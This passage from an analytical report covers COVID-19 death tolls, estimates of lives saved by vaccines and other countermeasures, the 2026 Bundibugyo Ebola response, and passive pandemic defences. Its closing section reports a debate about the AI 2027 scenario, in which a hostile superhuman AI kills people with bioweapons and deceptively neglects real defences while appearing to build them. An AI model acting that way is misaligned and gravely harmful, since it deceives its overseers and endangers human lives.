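Strict controls kept infections low in China until December 2022, so when Omicron spread widely, most people had been vaccinated but few had caught earlier variants. Cai and colleagues had predicted about 1.5 million deaths if the controls ended. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites an estimate that, after the controls ended, 1.87 million more people aged 30 and over died than expected, or about 0.13% of the population. The estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches, but it suggests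 that Omicron could still kill many people who had no immunity from earlier infections.

By 2023, COVID-19 had become one serious infectious disease among several. In the WHO figures that Anderson reports, it was the leading cause of death in 2021 but ranked 14th in 2023. It killed 0.9 million people that year, a third as many as the 2.7 million killed by other lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia. Global life expectancy was 73.3 years, almost back to the 2019 level of 73.4.

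If the average person caught the virus once every two years, 0.9 million deaths a year would mean an infection fatality rate of about 0.02%, far below the 2020 level. The two-year interval is an assumption, since few countries still measure infections.

Reported deaths are a poor measure of the death toll since then. Countries had reported 7.0 million deaths by the end of 2023 and 7.1 million by June 2026, but by 2023 there were already about nine additional excess deaths for every reported one. The virus still causes waves of severe illness, and booster vaccines still benefit older people in particular.

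### What the toll implies about a worse pandemic

Sceptics of catastrophic pandemics, including the biologist Claus Wilke, find this record reassuring. Almost no one was immune to the new virus at first, and it reached most of humanity despite travel bans and lockdowns, yet it killed at most about a third of one percent. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, and people who survived one infection were much less likely to die of the next. Even in Manaus, where health services collapsed, the great majority of people survived.

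The reply is that COVID-19's death toll was low because its infection fatality rate (IFR) was low. By November 2021, 3.39 billion people had caught the virus, according to Barber and colleagues. With the same spread, about 340 million people would have died at an IFR of 10%, and 1.7 billion at an IFR of 50%. Immunity from infection would not have prevented those deaths, because it came too late for anyone whose first infection was fatal.

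The fall in England's IFR is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that immunity would limit deaths in a more lethal pandemic. It shows that immunity can cut the risk of death by about 90%, but most people gained that immunity from a vaccine or from an infection they were very likely to survive. If a disease killed half of the people it infected, immunity from infection would protect only the survivors, and the others could be saved only by a vaccine that reached them before the disease did. About a fifth of the world had caught SARS-CoV-2 by the end of 2020, when vaccination had barely begun. At an IFR of 10%, that many infections would have caused roughly 156 million deaths.

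These calculations also have a weakness, because they assume that a deadlier virus would have spread just as far. Governments and the public decided how much disruption to accept for a disease that most people survived. Over half of countries had total bans on international travel by April 2020, but Our World in Data notes that many relaxed them within months. A disease that killed one in ten of the infected would have given people far stronger reasons to stay at home and governments stronger reasons to keep borders closed. A few countries did keep SARS-CoV-2 out for most of two years.

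The near-universal spread of COVID-19 is good evidence that containment can fail, but it does not show that containment would fail against a much deadlier disease. The low death toll is poor evidence that a future pandemic would kill few people, because it mostly reflects the infection fatality rate of one virus. We cannot infer from COVID-19 how likely another pathogen, natural or engineered, is to have a much higher rate.

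Before vaccines, SARS-CoV-2 killed about a fifth of infected 90-year-olds, yet it still spread through care homes. If everyone had faced that risk, the first year's infections would have killed about 310 million people, but a disease that dangerous to younger people might have spread quite differently. Younger people rarely died of COVID-19, so they had much less reason to fear the virus, and they brought it into the care homes.

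## How many COVID-19 deaths did countermeasures prevent?

Researchers can only estimate how many people COVID-19 would have killed without vaccines, drugs or precautions. For vaccines alone, their estimates range from about 2.5 million to almost 20 million lives saved.

### Eleven months to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 around 10 January 2020. The first trial volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked. On 8 December a British hospital gave the first dose outside a trial. Vaccine development typically takes a decade or more (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026, *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*), but this time it took eleven months from genome to first dose, most of which went on testing. The 100 Days Mission, a later international plan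 for faster vaccines, would have to shorten testing the most.

Close to a fifth of the world had caught the virus before vaccination began, and most people waited many more months for a dose. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 8 December 2021, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 3.57% in low-income countries. Rich countries had bought much of the supply, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, received its doses late and sometimes close to their expiry dates. Many people who were offered a vaccine also did not want it.

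COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021, but 41 countries fell short. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting this target would have prevented another 157,000 deaths, and meeting WHO's target of 40% in every country would have prevented 599,000. These numbers are fairly small partly because the poorest countries have young populations, and partly because, as Benjamin and colleagues point out, many people there had already gained immunity from infection before the vaccine reached them.

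### How many lives vaccines saved

The best-known estimate, which is also the highest, comes from Watson and colleagues. They fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries, leaving out China. For each country, they estimated how many people a typical case would have infected at each point if nobody had been immune. This number changes with behaviour, government rules and new variants. They then kept these numbers the same, ran the model without vaccines, and counted the additional deaths.

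A model fitted to excess deaths gave an estimate of 19.8 million deaths prevented by vaccines in the first year, out of 31.4 million that would otherwise have occurred. When the model was fitted only to the deaths that countries had reported, the estimate was 14.4 million.

Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimate that vaccines saved far fewer lives, 2.5 million over the whole period from 2020 to 2024, or one for every 5,400 doses (EATG, *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*). About 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. By the same estimate, vaccines saved only about 2,000 of the 4 billion people under 30 (The Washington Times, 2025).

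A team from the University of Southern California and Brown University used observed excess deaths in 141 countries rather than a simulated epidemic. They estimated that vaccination saved 2.4 million lives and would have saved 670,000 more if countries had shared the doses equitably (Brown University, 2023). Their estimate covers only the first eight months of vaccination, so its similarity to that of Ioannidis and colleagues does not show that the two agree.

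| Estimate | Coverage | Lives saved, with range where available |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, from excess deaths | 185 countries, December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 million (19.1 to 20.4) |
| Watson and colleagues, from reported deaths | 185 countries, December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 million (13.7 to 15.9) |
| USC and Brown team | 141 countries, first eight months of vaccination | 2.4 million |
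| Ioannidis and colleagues | World, 2020 to 2024 | 2.5 million (1.4 to 4.0) |

Benjamin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the highest estimate, say it exceeds the others mainly because it uses excess deaths and includes indirect protection. Indirect protection means that some unvaccinated people avoided infection because vaccinated people passed the virus on less often. They say a separate estimate of 4.1 million by Sevilla and colleagues is lower because it relied on reported COVID-19 data instead of excess deaths.

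Those two reasons do not fully explain the gap with Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate. Switching from excess to reported deaths removes 5.4 million of the 19.8 million, and indirect protection accounts for only 21% of the total, or 4.3 million. Subtracting both still leaves about 10 million lives saved, four times the lower estimate. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how many people would have caught the virus without a vaccine, how likely it was to kill them, and how well vaccines prevented that. In the article on EATG's site, Ioannidis told *Infectious Disease Special Edition* that the early estimates overstated vaccine effectiveness, took too little account of how it fades, and relied on less credible infection fatality rates.

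Vaccine protection did fade, but the high estimate covers only the first year, before most of the decline. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* cites an analysis of 50 studies in which the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were at first 84% to 86% effective at preventing hospital admission, then fell to between 50% and 80% with time and new variants.

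The more serious weakness of the high estimate is that it assumes people would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because most people were vaccinated, and in the simulation without vaccines, people in those countries relax just as much. This leads to 66 additional deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries in one year. At an IFR of about 1%, close to England's in January 2021, roughly two thirds of the population would have to catch the virus. It is hard to believe that governments and the public would have let that happen. Watson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they didn't adjust for it because nobody can predict how people would have responded.

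Regional evidence casts doubt on the low estimate. In *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination*, Savinkina, Weinberger and colleagues (2024) calculate that vaccines prevented 1.18 million deaths in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries by May 2022. Those countries have less than a tenth of the world's people, so it would be odd if they accounted for almost half of the lives saved worldwide by 2024, as the low estimate implies. Ioannidis's earlier estimate of the average IFR was also probably too low, and a lower IFR implies that vaccines prevented fewer deaths.

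Some studies estimate the deaths vaccines prevented from observed death rates, without simulating an epidemic in which nobody was vaccinated. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes the usual method, which subtracts the weekly death rate of vaccinated people from that of people not yet vaccinated, then multiplies the difference by the number vaccinated. If 30 per million unvaccinated people and 5 per million vaccinated people die in a week, then vaccinating 10 million people prevents 250 deaths that week. This method assumes the epidemic would have followed the same course without vaccines, so it does not count deaths prevented by reduced transmission.

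The true number is probably between the extremes, from several million to somewhat over 10 million. Even in the highest estimate, the 31.4 million deaths simulated for a year without vaccines are only 0.4% of the world's population. So vaccines may have prevented most of the deaths that would have occurred in 2021, but they are not the reason COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity.

The share of deaths that vaccines prevented depended heavily on when vaccination began relative to waves of infection. In *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months*, Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025) modelled the beginning of vaccination in four places and estimated that vaccines reduced deaths by 51% in São Paulo, 16% in Lombardy, 10% in British Columbia and 1% in London. London started vaccinating first, but its large winter wave was already under way, and most people there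 got their first dose after the peak. São Paulo started six weeks later, but before two large waves.

### The dexamethasone trial

Doctors had no proven drug for COVID-19 in early 2020. A British trial called RECOVERY found one within three months. The drug was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades to reduce inflammation.

*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* describes the design of RECOVERY, a trial that tested several treatments at once in 176 National Health Service hospital organisations. Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, the trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to receive 6 milligrams of dexamethasone a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 to receive usual care alone. Their average age was 66. At the start, 16% were on a ventilator or similar machine, 60% were receiving oxygen without one, and 24% needed neither. The main outcome was death from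 any cause within 28 days.

*Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 29.3% of patients on ventilators died when given dexamethasone, compared with 41.4% of those not given it. That is about one life saved for every eight patients treated. For patients on oxygen alone, the drug reduced the risk of death by 18%. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Of these, 17.8% died with the drug and 14% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The likely explanation is that an excessive immune response does much of the damage in severe cases, while patients with milder cases still need a strong immune response to fight the virus.

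Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, which *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists among the trial's limitations, along with the high death rate among patients who received usual care. That knowledge could have changed other aspects of care, but it is unlikely to explain a 12-percentage-point difference in death rates among ventilated patients.

Across all hospitalized patients, dexamethasone lowered the death rate from 25.7% to 22.9%, preventing about one in nine deaths. NHS England claimed in March 2021 that the drug had already saved 22,000 lives in the United Kingdom and a million worldwide. The worldwide figure looks too high. To save a million people at that rate, doctors would have had to treat a group in which 9 million people would otherwise have died, but the world had only about 4.5 to 6 million excess deaths in 2020.

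The same trial had shown eleven days earlier that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were already prescribing, did not work. Getting both results so quickly required a large national health system and thousands of severely ill patients to enrol.

### How people respond to rising deaths

When people read that deaths from a disease are rising, they tend to cut their contacts. This lowers the effective reproduction number, and deaths fall some weeks later. People then relax, and the epidemic can grow again.

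Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics*, added this feedback to a standard epidemic model. In a simplified version,

effective reproduction number = R0 × S / (1 + D/H)

where S is the susceptible share of the population, D is the number of deaths per day, and H is the number of deaths per day at which people become cautious enough to halve transmission. Suppose R0 is 3, almost everyone is still susceptible, and H is 20. The effective number is exactly 1 when there are 40 deaths a day. With fewer deaths than that, people are careless enough for the epidemic to grow, and with more, they are careful enough for it to shrink.

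The epidemic therefore tends to settle on a long plateau instead of rising to one sharp peak. It can also overshoot the plateau and come in waves, because people react to deaths, which lag infections by several weeks. Many countries saw both patterns in 2020, long before enough people were immune for immunity to explain them.

In this model, the plateau in daily deaths depends on how many deaths people tolerate, not on the IFR. Forty deaths a day means 8,000 infections a day at an IFR of 0.5%, but only 800 at 5%. People would therefore react to a deadlier disease after fewer infections, at least while they could afford to stay at home.

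There is good evidence that people reacted on their own. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile phone location data to count customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses between March and May 2020, and found that visits fell by about 60%. Most states and many counties ordered people to stay at home during those weeks, so a simple comparison of places before and after the orders would make the orders appear to have caused almost all of the fall, even if many people stayed away by choice.

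That comparison can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of government orders, because a local outbreak both frightens customers and prompts officials to act. To separate them, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county line. In one such area on the Mississippi, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under stay-at-home orders, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. If people on both sides were about equally afraid, any difference between the two sides was due to the order.

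Orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits. Visits started to drop before most orders took effect, fell further where more people had died locally, and fell most at the busiest shops, as one would expect if customers were avoiding crowds. When states lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. In a later update covering the rest of 2020, Goolsbee and Syverson found effects of nearly the same size, 7.7% when states lifted orders in the summer and 8.9% when some reimposed them in the autumn.

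These results cover only shopping, however, which is just one way to catch a virus. Schools and offices had often closed in both states, and the comparison cannot detect the effect of rules that applied on both sides of the river. An order in Illinois may also have alarmed people in Iowa. The study is strong evidence that fear alone can keep people away from shops, but weaker evidence that government rules did little to slow infection.

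It is harder to tell how much vaccines made people relax. Li and colleagues tested four models in which some people drop their precautions after vaccination begins. In two of them, people relax faster as more of the population is vaccinated and become careful again as daily deaths rise. These additions reduced the error in matching weekly deaths by 2% to 10% in three of the four regions, which was not enough to justify the more complicated models. If people did relax, it was probably a minority. Different assumptions about behaviour can produce nearly the same curve of deaths, so death counts alone may never show how much people relaxed.

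### What reviews found on masks and distancing rules

Reviews of mask research reached different conclusions largely because they included different kinds of studies. *Effectiveness of public health measures in reducing the incidence of covid-19* (Talic, Shah and colleagues, 2021) pooled mostly observational studies and found 53% fewer infections with mask wearing and 25% fewer with physical distancing. The 53% figure is likely too high, because people who choose to wear masks are probably more careful in other ways too.

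Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023) reviewed only randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence. They found that promoting masks made little or no difference to confirmed infections, with a range from 28% fewer to 42% more. Cochrane's editor-in-chief said the review was inconclusive, after many newspapers had reported it as showing that masks do not work. Most of the trials took place before COVID-19, and many people asked to wear masks did not wear them consistently.

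In the largest mask trial during the pandemic, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in a random half of 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 340,000 adults in all. Mask wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%, or 11% in villages that received surgical masks. The effect of cloth masks was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial suggests that masks help, but because fewer than a third of villagers changed their habits, it does not show how much masks would help if everyone wore one.

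Estimates of the effect of lockdowns differ even more. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated that government measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023), in *Did Lockdowns Work?*, concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3%.

These estimates use different baselines. Flaxman and colleagues compared what happened with an epidemic in which nobody took any precautions, and attributed the whole fall in transmission to government measures. The evidence from American shops makes that hard to accept. Herby and colleagues compared strict rules with recommendations alone, under which people would still have been cautious. Critics also objected to their choice of studies and the heavy weight they gave to a few. Together, the two estimates suggest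 that cautious behaviour saved a very large number of lives in 2020, but they don't show how much of that caution required a law.

The USC and Brown team thought vaccines and treatments had prevented deaths much more effectively than lockdowns and mask mandates, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. That may well be true per person, but there was no vaccine in 2020. Everyone who avoided infection until 2021 and then got vaccinated was protected by both kinds of measures.

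### Islands that closed their borders

New Zealand shut its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents on 19 March 2020 and began a strict lockdown six days later, when it had about 200 known cases. By 8 June it had no known cases. Returning New Zealanders then spent two weeks in guarded hotels, and when the virus escaped, the government ended most of the outbreaks with further lockdowns.

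COVID-19 had killed about 50 people in New Zealand by the end of 2021. Deaths from all causes were below the expected number, partly because the closed border and the lockdown also kept influenza out. The virus spread widely only in early 2022, after more than 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two vaccine doses. Several thousand New Zealanders have since died of it. At the world's average rate of one excess death per 290 people, New Zealand, with a population of 5.1 million, would have lost about 17,600.

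Other islands had similar results. Taiwan recorded fewer than ten COVID-19 deaths in 2020, despite its close links with China. Australia recorded about 900, most of them in one wave in Melbourne that began when the virus spread from quarantine hotels. Tonga, Kiribati and several other Pacific nations had no widespread outbreak until 2022.

Acting early made this much easier. Hochberg simulated an outbreak in a country of about 70 million. A government that acted when 100 people were infectious had to cut transmission by about 60% to have no more than 100 infectious people two months later. If it waited until 100,000 were infectious, it had to stop transmission almost completely. New Zealand had time because the virus spread elsewhere first. The country confirmed its first case on 28 February, eight weeks after China reported the outbreak.

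Geography and money also helped. New Zealand has no land border and few international airports, and it produces more food than its people eat. Cargo ships kept arriving throughout. The government could afford to pay wages during lockdowns and run quarantine hotels for two years. Most people also followed the rules.

Being an island did not keep the virus out of Britain, which let most travellers enter without quarantine until June 2020. Genetic studies later traced its first wave to more than 1,000 separate introductions.

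A closed border also only delays an outbreak. Hong Kong is not an island state, but it controlled its borders just as strictly and had recorded only a little over 200 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. Most of its residents over 80 were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived, and about 9,000 people died within a few months. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines saved relatively few lives in places like New Zealand, because in their model the virus stays suppressed there even without vaccines. The difference between New Zealand's and Hong Kong's outcomes in 2022 suggests that this estimate is too low.

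## Could countermeasures keep up with a deadlier pandemic?

Delaying an outbreak saves the most lives if a vaccine or treatment arrives before the delay ends. The death toll of a deadlier pandemic would therefore depend on how fast the outbreak grows compared with how fast people can detect it, make a vaccine and deliver it.

The speed of the outbreak depends on its doubling time, the number of days in which total infections double. While growth is steady,

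infections after t days = infections at detection × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. The table assumes that doctors notice the disease when 1,000 people have caught it and that nobody changes their behaviour afterwards.

| Doubling time | Infections 100 days after detection | Days until a tenth of humanity has caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Nearly everyone the disease can reach | 59 |
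| 7 days | 20 million | 138 |
| 14 days | 141,000 | 275 |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 590 |

Detecting an outbreak at 100 infections instead of 1,000 gives responders only 3.3 more doubling times. That is 10 days if infections double every three days, and 23 days if they double every week.

Slowing the spread can help much more. Suppose people pass the disease on about five days after catching it, so that 100 days contain 20 rounds of infection. If each case infects three others on average, a single case leads to about 3.5 billion new cases in the last round (3^20). If precautions reduce that average to 1.2, a single case leads to about 38 (1.2^20).

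Omicron is the best recent example of a fast outbreak. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within six weeks 149 countries had found it, and reported infections worldwide peaked about two months after the report. A vaccine designed for Omicron in 100 days would have been ready on 4 March 2022, by which time the largest wave was over in many countries. Britain approved the first Omicron vaccine that August.

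Omicron had some advantages that a deadlier virus might lack. By then, many people had stopped taking strict precautions, partly because they were vaccinated and expected to survive. But its spread shows that a 100-day vaccine could arrive too late unless something else slowed the outbreak.

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, proposed cutting the time to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen to 100 days. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies supported the idea, and the 100 Days Mission now covers tests and treatments too. The mission aims to have accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments and a vaccine authorised for emergency use within 100 days of recognising a threat, according to the *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat,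 which tracks progress towards the goal. By day 100 the vaccine should be ready for production at scale, but vaccinating billions of people would take much longer.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what the Mission would have achieved in the last pandemic. They extended the model that Watson and colleagues had used, again leaving out China. They simulated vaccination in 180 countries and territories starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome and 232 days earlier than vaccination really began. In the simulation, each country vaccinated people at the same pace as it really did.

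In this simulation, 8.33 million fewer people died by the end of 2021, a reduction of 57%. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.80 million of the lives saved, because many of them had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived. High-income countries accounted for only 1.33 million, because their real vaccination campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could.

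The 8.33 million figure assumes that people and governments would have been as cautious with an early vaccine as they were without one. Barnsley and colleagues also simulated governments lifting restrictions over two months once they had vaccinated 80% of adults (in rich countries) or 80% of people over 60 (elsewhere). The number of lives saved fell to 5.76 million, but countries spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. This estimate is probably more realistic, because many governments did use vaccination to get out of lockdown.

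Faster vaccine delivery would have helped too. In the model, avoiding supply shortages and vaccinating at least 40% of people in every country in the first year saves 11.01 million lives if restrictions stay the same and 9.20 million if governments lift them early.

All of these estimates assume that an effective vaccine is possible, which isn't true of every disease. Scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for four decades without success. The model also assumes that factories could have increased production as quickly in April 2020 as they did the following winter, and that earlier vaccination would not have changed which variants appeared. CEPI paid for the study, but the researchers had full control over its design.

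The result also depends on how slowly COVID-19 spread. Most people had not caught it by the end of 2020, so an April vaccine could have reached them before they were infected. Against a disease that spread as fast as Omicron, the same vaccine would have saved far fewer lives.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In January 2026 IPPS judged that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". A real test began four months later, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks, and Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) says researchers had concentrated on its more common relative, Zaire, for which a vaccine exists.

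Some steps in the Bundibugyo response were very fast. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of Oxford University's vaccine. Volunteers received the first trial doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16.

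By 25 August, day 100 after WHO declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo ebolavirus, two vaccines designed for the virus were in small safety trials, but regulators had approved neither. According to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026), WHO had listed three diagnostic tests for emergency use, while researchers were still evaluating tests for use near the patient. A trial of two antiviral treatments had enrolled its 200th patient within 14 weeks, faster than any earlier randomised trial of Ebola treatments, but had not yet shown whether either worked.

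Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine entered an efficacy trial, which tests whether it prevents disease, on 30 November, day 197. By 29 November, DR Congo had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine, which used the same technology, had entered an efficacy trial less than five months after the virus's genome was published.

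The main delays were outside manufacturing. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that about 620,000 doses had already been made. But researchers still had to show that the vaccine was safe and effective, in an area of armed conflict. According to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), laboratories also lacked a quick way to measure immune responses to the virus, and agreements for moving samples across borders caused delays. Lurie and Kelland thought case reporting and contact tracing were too weak in August to support an effective vaccination campaign, even if a vaccine had been ready.

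The outbreak is an imperfect model for a pandemic. A respiratory disease spreading in rich countries would attract far more money, and a trial produces results faster when more people are catching the disease. But the Mission missed its target even though Ebola spreads slowly compared with respiratory viruses and scientists had studied its family for more than a decade.

### Defences that work before anyone identifies the pathogen

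Vaccines have to match the pathogen, but respirators and air filters can reduce exposure to many different pathogens. People can buy and install them years before scientists identify a new disease.

**Protective equipment** matters most for people who keep hospitals, electricity, water and food supplies running. The US workplace safety regulator gives a properly fitted half-mask respirator a protection factor of 10, meaning the wearer should breathe in no more than a tenth of the contaminant in the surrounding air. Full-face respirators usually have a factor of 50, and the best powered respirators have a factor of 1,000.

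Full protective equipment seems to work well when used carefully. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied 420 health workers sent to Wuhan for six to eight weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All wore protective suits, masks, gloves and goggles or face shields, and none became infected. The study had no comparison group, though, and these workers had training and close supervision.

Respirators are less impressive in ordinary use. In a trial of 2,862 American health workers, Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues (2019) found that 8.2% of those assigned N95 respirators caught influenza in a season, compared with 7.2% of those assigned surgical masks, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants wore their masks or respirators only near patients with respiratory illness, so many may have caught influenza elsewhere. Nobody has tested the effect of equipping a country's whole essential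 workforce with good respirators and training people to wear them throughout a shift. That would require much larger stockpiles, since many hospitals ran short of even basic masks in early 2020.

**Cleaner air** reduces the amount of virus that people breathe in. In the standard model of airborne infection,

chance of infection = 1 − exp(−dose)

and the dose in a well-mixed room is inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If an hour in a room carries a 20% risk, four times as much clean air lowers it to about 5%. Filters can supply that air without bringing in cold air from outside.

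Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues (2022) compared COVID-19 infections in more than 10,000 Italian classrooms. Pupils in classrooms with the strongest mechanical ventilation had about 80% lower risk of infection than pupils in classrooms without any. Only 316 classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and their schools may have differed in other ways. Clean air in one building also can't prevent infections at home or on the bus.

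**Far-ultraviolet light**, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength than the ultraviolet light in older germicidal lamps. It inactivates microbes but barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that far-UVC lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by 98%.

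It is less clear how many illnesses this would prevent. The longest record comes from older ultraviolet lamps that shine above people's heads. During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia-area schools in 1941, 13% of susceptible children caught it in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54% in those without. Later school trials found much smaller effects, probably because children also caught measles outside class. In a 2025 trial of older-type ultraviolet devices in Australian care homes, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues found 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. No city or country has installed far-UVC widely enough to measure its effect on an epidemic.

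**Early-warning monitoring** looks for pathogens in sewage, in air or in samples from travellers. It has worked for known viruses. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage, and health authorities offered booster vaccines to children before anyone was paralysed. Karthikeyan, Levy and colleagues (2022) detected new COVID-19 variants in San Diego sewage up to 14 days before tests on patients did. If infections doubled every week, a 14-day warning would let the response start when a quarter as many people were infected.

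Finding a pathogen that nobody has seen before is harder. It requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and recognising that some of it is new and dangerous. Pilot programmes do this, but none has yet given the first warning of a pandemic.

The research organisation RAND ran ten exercises for 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. The ranking shows what these experts would want in a crisis, but it doesn't measure how much earlier a monitoring network would detect one.

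### Does biology favour the attacker?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they do this extremely quickly, he says, much of the damage will already have occurred. He supports research into vaccines, air cleaning, monitoring and protective equipment, and thinks better technology might eventually favour defence. Until then, he would rely mainly on preventing attacks.

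Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic about defence. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a scenario in which a superhuman AI uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary new technology while defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, other AI systems should be able to install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

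Buterin estimates that such defences could together reduce R0 by a factor of 10 to 20. For example, cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a general boost to the immune system 1.5-fold:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. An 18-fold reduction would bring an R0 of 15 down to 0.83, so the outbreak would shrink. A tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.5, so measles would still spread among people with no immunity.

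Each factor is a guess, and some would be hard to achieve. To reduce transmission fourfold, cleaner air would have to prevent three quarters of all infections, including those at home. Warnings would reduce transmission threefold only if infected people found out almost at once and stayed away from others, which many could not afford to do for long.

Coverage matters even more. Suppose the full 18-fold reduction applies to half of all contacts and the other half are unprotected. The share of transmission that remains is

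0.5 + 0.5/18 ≈ 0.53

so the overall reduction is only 1.9-fold. An R0 of 3 falls to about 1.6, and the outbreak still grows. However, even this would slow the outbreak a lot. Over 20 rounds of infection, one case would lead to about 10,000 cases in the last round instead of 3.5 billion, which could give a 100-day vaccine time to work.

Kokotajlo (2025), in a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular biological attack. But he questioned who would prepare, because in his scenario the most capable AI systems are all hostile and could neglect the defences that mattered while making a show of building others. Tom Davidson, another participant, was more hopeful that people would notice, since human experts could draw up their own list of defences and compare it with the AI's. He also thought that a rival's six-month lead in AI would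 matter less if a takeover required years of physical construction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected in the same discussion that societies rarely build defences before they need them, and that even COVID-19 had not led to huge investment in fast defences. This objection applies equally whether the attacker is a hostile AI or a person.

Amodei is right that defences begun after an outbreak are too slow. The first COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months, and the Bundibugyo response also came too late. His argument is weaker for defences already in place, because a filter that runs all day works before anyone has detected a new disease. He also leaves out the precautions that frightened people take on their own.

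Buterin shows that strong defence is physically plausible, but not that anyone will build it in time. His argument also assumes AI far beyond what existed when he wrote. For a pandemic in the next few years, Amodei's pessimism about rapid response is better supported.

### Preparedness since 2025

Governments have mostly been cutting the budgets that would pay for such defences. In August 2025 the US agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs ended 22 projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer COVID-19 vaccines. Officials valued the cuts at $500 million, although IPPS thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid out. The US government also closed its antiviral research centres and a programme for next-generation COVID-19 vaccines. Britain, Germany and France reduced their spending on global health and research.

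Funding had begun to fall before those cuts. In the 2024 financial year, spending on tests, treatments and vaccines fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other dangerous diseases that IPPS tracked. Spending on technologies that could work against many diseases rose by 21%, but the US government was the largest funder of those too. Only three vaccine candidates in the group moved to a later stage of trials.

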